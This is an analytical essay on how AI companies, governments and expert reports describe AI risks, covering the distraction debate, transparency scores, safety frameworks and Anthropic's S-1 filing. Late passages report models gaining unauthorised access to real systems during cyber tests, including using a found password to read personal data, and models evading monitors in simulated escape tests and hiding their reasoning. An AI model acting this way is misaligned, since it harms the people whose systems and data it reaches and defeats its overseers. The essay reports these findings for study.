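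A company has an interest in how its models are described even when the language is technical, and this matters most when it decides whether a model has crossed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic gains by describing a model as capable when selling it, but by describing it as limited when arguing that it is still below a danger threshold, because crossing the threshold would oblige the company to take further precautions. The remark about failures of judgement may be accurate, but it also serves Anthropic's interests in a chapter on biological threats, just as praise for the model's inventiveness does on a product page.

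Mowshowitz's reading of the November card shows how much these decisions still depend on judgement. He agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. He thinks such decisions depend on "vibes" once the data are in, and that most of them are good. He rejected the card's conclusion that the model had not crossed a separate threshold on autonomy. A few days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

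## Whether warnings of catastrophe push present harms out of view

Brown was writing about promises when he said that promoters push a technology's social costs to the margin, but many critics of the AI industry think warnings can have the same effect. In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The talk continued and, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

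El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that talk of superintelligence diverts policymakers' money and attention, lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. He does not measure these effects.

The distraction claim is that present harms would get more attention if fewer people warned of catastrophe. Showing that present harms get too little attention is not enough to establish it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether the warnings caused each alleged effect, and whether that effect draws anything away from present harms. Investment in AI rose while people were talking about extinction, for example, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

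Warnings of catastrophe might lead companies to leave present harms out of what they publish, the public to stop caring about them, or policymakers to neglect them. Any of these could happen without the others.

### What companies leave out

The ideal evidence on companies would compare how many words they write about jobs, energy, copyright, mental health and bias with how many they write about catastrophe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports a search for safety keywords in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Information security came up in 288 cards; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256; and harmful bias in 183.

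Weapons came up more often than bias, by about seven to five. But this tally counts a passing mention the same as a chapter. The results also depended mostly on which company had made the model, so a few companies' habits could have produced the gap. Many of the 500 models are also small or old, and far from the frontier.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked much more closely at present harms, though they did not count catastrophic ones. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On each subject, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. The average for industry was 0.56.

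Environmental reporting fell furthest, from an average score above 2 for models released in mid-2022 to below 0.3 for those released in mid-2025. Scores for bias also fell, to 0.32 by spring 2025, but recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. Only 8% of the reports mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators.

Reuel and colleagues then interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product or "if regulation forces us". Others mentioned the lack of good tests. None of the interviewees quoted blamed a preoccupation with catastrophe.

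The scores also allow a rough check of the causal claim. If warnings crowded out present harms, the companies that warn most should report least about those harms. Anthropic scored 0 on environmental costs, but so did the French company Mistral, which is not known for talk of extinction. Google, whose AI chief signed the extinction statement, had the highest overall average of the 16 developers that Reuel and colleagues chose to display, at 1.30. Meta, whose leaders did not sign, came next with 1.18, and Mistral was near the bottom with 0.32. These scores show no obvious pattern, though 16 developers are too few to rule one out.

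Companies are even less open about copyright. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100 for what they disclose, down from 58 a year earlier, though the fall may partly reflect changes to the questions. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, and were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. They have a financial reason to be quiet about training data, since Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, adds that the 13 companies share little or nothing about environmental or societal impact.

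Company research has similar gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only about 4% dealt with high-stakes problems of products in use. After adjusting for shared authorship, these included nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and two on copyright. None examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the counted topic closest to mental health.

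Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. Their comparison group weakens the second explanation. Papers from six leading American universities reached only 6%, though most of their authors have no chatbot to sell and no statement on extinction risk to uphold.

Companies do write about some present harms. The 75 public documents that De and colleagues read discuss bias and misinformation as well as bioweapons, and sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the best-covered subject in Reuel and colleagues' scores. An interviewee said that businesses worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation. Developers therefore seem fairly willing to discuss what a model might say or do, from slurs to pathogen recipes, and much less willing to discuss what went into making it, such as electricity, other people's books and the wages of data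 workers. The sociology of expectations would predict these omissions, but the reasons developers give are embarrassment, expense and legal risk, which would all remain if nobody mentioned extinction.

### What the public worries about

The best-tested part of the claim is the effect on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi filed their hypotheses before collecting the data (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

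Participants in three groups each read five headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

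Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares their ratings of immediate harms with the control group's. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and the usual cut-off is 0.05.

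| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If warnings distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. The only negative one is the drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one. Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it does not rule out an effect specific to Britain, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

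Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Human extinction would presumably have the larger impact, so participants may not have taken the question literally.

The experiments have two limits as a test of distraction. First, ratings don't force a choice. A participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two studies, which do force a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Second, five headlines in one survey can't show what years of coverage might do. However, by 2024 participants had already lived through a year of prominent talk about extinction, and the control group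 still put immediate harms first.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that the debate about long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, gives a fairer reading. It counts the result as evidence against the simple claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

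Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between the scenario and their own lives. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

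Recent polling partly fits this. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans from September, the month Coxon's resignation set off a new wave of alarm. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm, while only about half gave that priority to promoting innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders his main worry was losing his job to "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate.

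Americans in the poll cared as much about jobs as about loss of control, even while warnings about loss of control were prominent. Like the experiments, the poll is limited because respondents could call everything important. It also can't show a trend, and "human control" might mean anything from preventing an AI takeover to having a person check a benefits decision.

Specialists' concerns are also spread across several kinds of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picking. The centralisation of power was chosen by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1% and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%.

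### What governments did

In *AI going rogue?*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most detailed academic case that talk of catastrophe has entered politics. They cite von der Leyen's 2023 speech, Bengio's role in the European code of practice, and California's SB 1047, which aimed to reduce harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to one imagined future is lost to other issues.

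These episodes show that the warnings had influence, but not that present harms lost out as a result. SB 1047 never became law. The alliance between Musk and Donald Trump, the American example that Bareis and colleagues call perhaps the most striking, is evidence against such an effect. They add that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring extinction to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

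Their study is mainly a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed who owns the technology, what infrastructure it needs or how politics shapes it. That is a serious gap in the academic literature, but it does not show what governments neglected.

Legislators acted on several present harms in the same period. In May 2025 the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn California's governor signed two AI laws within about two weeks. One requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In this case, at least, work on catastrophic risks did not stop legislators from addressing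 the harm chatbots can do to teenagers.

Present harms also reached the courts. By spring 2025 AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright suits, and families had sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. State attorneys general have since sued over chatbot harms. These suits are weak evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, because judges have to deal with the cases people bring, whatever is in the news.

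Political attention to AI can also grow. In the 2026 midterm campaigns, data centres became a prominent issue in several major races as concern about loss of control was increasing. Some measures address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* dismisses the rogue AI scenario, but argues that work on tangible problems would reduce any existential risk as well.

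It is harder to show that governments would have done more about present harms if they had heard less about extinction. One British decision might support this claim. In February 2025 the government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, a product of the Bletchley summit, to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the new remit included fraud and child sexual abuse, so ministers were choosing among present harms as well as looking to future ones. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords had called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

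The influence could also be slow and hard to see. A funding body might move a few grants each year from discrimination to loss of control, or a ministry might hire experts on bioweapons but none on labour law. Neither change would show up in a public survey or a list of new laws. Testing for it would mean tracking how research grants, committee hearings and regulators' staff have been divided among subjects since before 2023, and ideally comparing countries whose leaders took up the extinction warning with countries whose leaders ignored it.

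## How governments write about frontier risks

Governments are an imperfect check on what companies say about their own models. They can hire experts and have no chatbot to sell, but they want their countries to lead in the technology, and their agencies need budgets and a reason to exist. They don't publish everything they know, and much of what they know about the newest models comes from the companies that build them.

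### National strategies as promises

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), the standard study of government writing on AI, predates ChatGPT. It covers the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them published between 2017 and 2020. Its sample includes any document that a sitting government had labelled an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, such as a Chinese development plan, a summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

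All four governments described AI in much the same way, as a revolution that is coming whatever anyone does, and warned that a country that hesitates will lose its prosperity and security to faster rivals. They also said that the future is still uncertain, so the nation needs leaders to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these claims are inconsistent, because if AI will transform society whatever anyone does, a president has little to steer. The inconsistency is still useful to politicians, who can justify spending on AI by calling it inevitable and justify their own role by calling the future uncertain.

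The national AI strategies described very different futures. German officials wrote about factories and self-determination, and Macron about medicine, clean transport and humanism. The first Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to business. The Chinese government wanted systems that would detect "group cognition and psychological changes" to keep society stable. Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies performative because governments attach money and rules to them, which can lock a country into its chosen path. Leaders who make bold promises also come under pressure to deliver, as in the promise-requirement cycle.

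Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments add to the hype "instead of acting as critical watchdogs". This is a little unfair, since a national strategy is meant to rally people, and a government's watchdogs would publish elsewhere. Bareis and Katzenbach also did not track spending to check whether any country was locked in.

The danger described in these strategies is mostly that of going without AI. The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt it would leave the United States with obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Bareis and Katzenbach add that fear can serve leaders as well as hope does, because a bleak scenario casts them as rescuers and makes unpopular decisions easier to defend. Since 2023 governments have also warned about the technology itself, so one can check whether they use those warnings in the same way.

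### Four documents compared

Four official texts make a reasonable sample. The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. The summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The second Trump administration issued *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. The newest is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which an expert team led by Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research for the governments that had met at Bletchley.

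| Document | Risks named | Evidence cited | How it treats uncertainty | Benefits promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | Social harms such as bias and job losses; misuse; loss of control | More than 270 footnotes, and intelligence assessments | Sets "some experts" against others | New drugs, faster diagnosis, higher productivity |
| Bletchley Declaration | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | None | A reason for urgency | Better public services, food security, clean energy |
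| AI Action Plan | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign rivals | Little research | Says the newest models "may" pose new risks | Growth, scientific discovery, military strength |
| Bengio and colleagues | Eight, from fraud and cyberattacks to job losses and loss of control | Research published before December 2025 | Lists the gaps in the evidence for each risk | Gains in health care, science and education, stated briefly |

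The British paper is more candid than its origins might suggest. It says nobody yet knew whether AI helped a would-be poisoner more than a web search did, because studies had not controlled for web search. It calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It also discusses subjects that AI companies rarely raise, such as the concentration of market power and developers' weak incentives to pay for safety. The review panel included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, though the government said the paper did not represent the panel's views.

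Two passages sound more like the older strategies. The paper said that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would permanently deny people its benefits, and that it was discussing the other risks to "galvanize action" so that the country could capture those benefits. The greatest danger was again that people would go without AI. After reporting at length how much experts disagreed about loss of control, the paper also concluded that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". That is defensible if the research is meant to estimate the likelihood, but it also means that no amount of expert doubt could have changed the conclusion.

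The paper also helped make the case for a new agency by noting that governments had little capacity to test models from outside. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on the day of publication and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to do this. The gap was real, and the institute was a sensible response. Still, a government about to open a testing agency has a reason to stress the need for testing.

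The paper's sources included intelligence assessments that readers could not see, according to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The prediction that AI would "almost certainly" make things easier for less skilled attackers may rest partly on these assessments, but outsiders cannot tell. An annex on future risks is easier to trace. The British government's science office produced it between April and September 2023 with the help of more than 50 experts (GO-Science, 2023).

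The Bletchley Declaration had to be acceptable to 28 countries, including China and the United States, and to the European Union. Its definition of frontier AI is almost word for word the one in the British paper, with some narrower systems added, which shows how much a host government can influence the wording. The strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which governments can easily agree on because it does not oblige them to do anything. The commitments are much weaker. The signatories resolve to identify risks and "as appropriate act", and the word "appropriate" appears nine times in about two pages.

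America's AI Action Plan plays down danger in general but calls for some specific precautions. It treats regulation as an obstacle to American dominance and tells officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risk. But it also calls for the government to test whether the most advanced models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It acknowledges that developers don't properly understand how their own models work, and proposes research to fix that.

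### Which vision of danger wins

Where do these different ideas of risk come from? Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for their origin in three sociotechnical imaginaries. They took one manifesto to stand for each:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments build an international "off switch".
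- Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* holds that more technology can solve any material problem and that the real threats are stagnation and regulation.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm AI does now to marginalised people, and defends their right to refuse a technology altogether.

Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, the people it values, its view of what science is for, and its view of how much power people have to change course. Their main finding is that all three texts present the future as settled unless people follow the writer's advice. DAIR's researchers reject the idea that technology has a fixed course, but they too expect AI to deepen inequality unless communities organise against it.

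Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same assumption in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of computing power, which assumes that bigger models are more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, so a "low-risk" system may cause harm when used in a way nobody foresaw. President Trump's January 2025 order called on the country to "act decisively" to keep its lead, which Oldenburg and Papyshev think resembles Andreessen's rhetoric.

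They admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and a resemblance between a manifesto and an order is weak evidence of influence. Several of their cases fit none of the three manifestos. Brazil, Russia and China mostly write about AI as a means to development or national strength, which is closer to what Bareis and Katzenbach found. The American example is more persuasive because the US government's official account of AI risk changed sharply within days of Trump's inauguration, although the models had not changed, a point they don't stress.

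Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments record the harms AI actually causes, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. This is good advice for biased hiring software but less good for risks that might leave no chance to revise the rules. They raise this objection themselves and leave it open, comparing AI with nuclear power, where regulators learned from accidents. The comparison helps only if people survive the first serious AI accident and can learn from it.

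### From safety to security

Governments' wording changed along with the politics. "Safety" covers accidents and malfunctions as well as attacks, whoever is responsible, while "security" suggests an enemy. The Bletchley summit was called the AI Safety Summit, but its successor in Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the one in Delhi a year later was the AI Impact Summit.

In the same month as the Paris meeting, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to leave bias aside. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet he gave the centre the security work of testing for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and assessing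 foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes for different reasons. Britain still wanted to emphasize severe dangers and chose "security" as a stronger word. The United States wanted to sound friendlier to industry, but it kept its focus on dangers that an enemy might exploit. Both governments gave less attention to risks that involve no adversary, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs.

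An agency's name is a poor guide to its work, however. The British institute still studies how people might lose control of AI, which is a safety question. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, leaving overseers less to read. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. Oldenburg and Papyshev also list bias among the institute's subjects, although that is hard to reconcile with what ministers announced.

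### When the rival is the risk

The British paper describes competition as a cause of danger, warning of a "race to the bottom" in which developers neglect safety to keep up, and of a similar problem among countries. In the Action Plan, the danger is that America might lose the race. The plan reasons that, since American models lead, the risks found in them show what hostile states will soon have. It also tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions.

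China and the United States were both citing foreign competition as a reason to pursue AI before the current models existed. China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were already pursuing it as a strategy. American documents from 2018 and 2019 urged speed because China was pursuing AI. Each government can cite the other's documents as proof that it has no choice but to compete.

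By November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives were calling the spread of Chinese AI models among American firms a security risk. They reported that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), the chairs accepted that companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and good, but warned that removing them later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

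Bengio and colleagues describe the risk of such models differently. Nobody can recall an open model after release, users can remove its safeguards, and misuse is hard to trace. These problems would apply equally to American and Chinese open models. The House chairs were worried instead about dependence on a rival and what that rival might have built into its software. That concern is reasonable, and governments have similar ones about telephone equipment. But the remedy the chairs proposed would not reduce the risk of misuse, and might increase it if more open models appeared.

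"The risk of open models" can mean the danger from the models themselves or the danger from a rival country making them, and a politician can move from one meaning to the other without noticing. If the danger would disappear were the same model from a friendly country, the text is about rivalry.

### Reasons to say less

The governments discussed so far publish warnings, but in December 2026 US officials apparently wanted less to be discovered, and perhaps less said. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), Digg's summary of a *New York Times* story, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, asked the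 companies to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies did not announce a pause. They also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, a claim outsiders cannot check without the details.

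There is a good reason for secrecy here. A precise description of a flaw in a code tells attackers how to break it, whereas a precise warning about job losses does no harm. Security researchers usually tell whoever can repair the flaw, allow time for the repair, and then publish. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wanted careful disclosure but no slowdown in research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

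The NSA's request is harder to interpret than a company's warning because the agency both defends American codes and reads other countries' messages. To protect American codes, it would want dangerous findings kept quiet until engineers had fixed the flaws, but to keep reading foreign messages it would want them kept quiet for longer. The reports don't show which motive mattered more.

This episode complicates any study of official texts, including those above, because researchers can only count the warnings that governments publish, and officials may publish least about the dangers they take most seriously. The sociology of expectations offers little help in understanding a state that thinks it benefits from staying silent.

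### Do experts write differently?

The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful example of how governments write about frontier risks because it contains writing by both ministers and scientists. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes in his foreword that cooperation can bring "security, opportunity and growth for every nation and every citizen". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, stresses open models and fair access to computing power, which India needs. Neither minister says how likely any danger is.

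The scientists' chapters are far more careful. Bengio and colleagues write that there is now robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They report that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, but say nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They find no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in jobs such as writing. They also say that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which suggests they were not trying to stoke fear.

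Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. British officials had concluded in 2023 that the risks needed research however likely they were.

Their independence has limits, though. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) states that the British government commissioned the report and that the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that commented on a draft. Companies also supplied some of the key evidence, so ministers who cite it are relying partly on the industry. The main new reason for concern about biological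 weapons was that several developers, after testing their models, could not rule out that the models would help a novice. Evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks came partly from the companies' own security analyses.

Scientists can also use promotional language. In his foreword, Bengio calls the report "the most rigorous assessment" available. According to the summary, misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption", a milder version of the argument the British government made in 2023.

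The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left them out to focus on frontier risks, as Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote. This is the clearest case yet of frontier risks displacing present harms in an official document, though the report still covers fraud, sexual images made without consent, and the loneliness of some people who use AI companions. It also refers readers to a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), for the wider picture. The panel, whose members include researchers from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde and South Africa, published a preliminary assessment of "opportunities, risks and impacts" in July. What policymakers learn about present harms from expert reports therefore depends on whether they read both.

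Experts also cannot stop politics from affecting who takes part. China nominated an adviser to the second report. The United States supported the first report but declined to back the second.

Careful reports also take a long time to produce. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to issue an update before the second report because the first was already going out of date. The second report covers only research from before December 2025. Its estimate that agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour was out of date within months, so statements that were cautious when written may now be too reassuring.

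A testing body can move faster, and it has its own results to report. The British institute's December 2026 study is a good example because it lets readers see what the testers did. They told models to escape from simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute describes the enclosures as weak, so the results don't show that a model could escape from a well-guarded one. It adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. An official seeking a bigger budget could have described the same experiment in much more frightening terms.

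Expert panels and testing bodies write differently from politicians, mostly for the better. They report measurements and say where the evidence ends, which politicians seldom do. But governments still commission and house them, and influence which dangers they examine. The British institute's reports are a good source on how well a monitor catches a misbehaving model, but not on whether that problem deserves more money than biased lending software, because ministers had already made that choice.

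## What commitments and laws make companies say about risk

Laws also affect how companies describe danger, as do the commitments companies make in their own policies. An executive who tells an interviewer that AI might end humanity usually takes on no obligation by saying so. The same claim in a safety framework, a share prospectus or a report to a regulator can cost the company money if it is false, and sometimes even if it is true.

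### From a warning to a threshold

A developer's warning that its models may one day help somebody make a biological weapon commits it to little, because the warning does not specify when the danger begins. A safety framework has to specify this. In it, the developer describes an ability that would worry it, such as giving real help to someone with only basic scientific training. It then chooses tests for that ability and lists the precautions it must take before releasing a model that has it, so a test result can delay a product. This is the promise-requirement cycle with a danger in place of a benefit, except that the developer writes the requirement itself.

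An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a rule that looked strict. The company could release a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and a fixed set of stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, was in place. In May 2025 Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. The warning changed the product, because the added filters sometimes blocked customers' legitimate questions.

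When crossing a threshold is expensive, a company has reasons to judge that its model falls just short, or to rewrite the threshold. Anthropic lists four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect between February and May 2026, the last of which revised a threshold. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Models and tests change quickly, so frequent revision is not necessarily a retreat, but version 3.0 did loosen the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member writing in a personal capacity expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

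Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both men describe the situation correctly, but the sociology of expectations gives more support to Mowshowitz's view. In van Lente's account, a promise binds because other people rearrange their plans around it, whatever its terms allow.

Anthropic's policy now presents the most demanding precautions as recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", a line quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Breaking a purely voluntary policy would bring only embarrassment, but California law has since added a fine.

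### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time files a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form contains the prospectus, which must include "risk factors", the main reasons the shares are a risky purchase.

The Securities Act of 1933 gives companies a strong reason to take the risk section of the filing for a share sale seriously. If the filing contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact needed to keep investors from being misled, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

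Lawyers list many dangers because leaving out one that later arrives could cost the company billions, and including it takes only a paragraph. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has tried to discourage padding. Since 2020 it has told companies to put generic risks at the end of the risk section and to add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages.

The risk factors section of Anthropic's S-1 took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages when the filing became public on 26 October 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people consider its machines an extinction risk. The length of a risk section is a better indication of how a company's lawyers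 write than of how dangerous its technology is.

More unusually, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. It also warned about ordinary commercial problems, such as its commitments to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

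Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most model misbehavior as an ordinary engineering problem. They disagree because Mills compares the filing with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but none of the passages she and Mills quote from the filing contains a probability.

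Anthropic was much more specific about past incidents. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. The law probably explains some of this difference. Federal appeal judges in California allowed investors to sue Google's parent company in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. The Facebook case concerned Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. A company can therefore write in general that its models "may" do harm, but it risks being sued if it writes this about harm they have already done.

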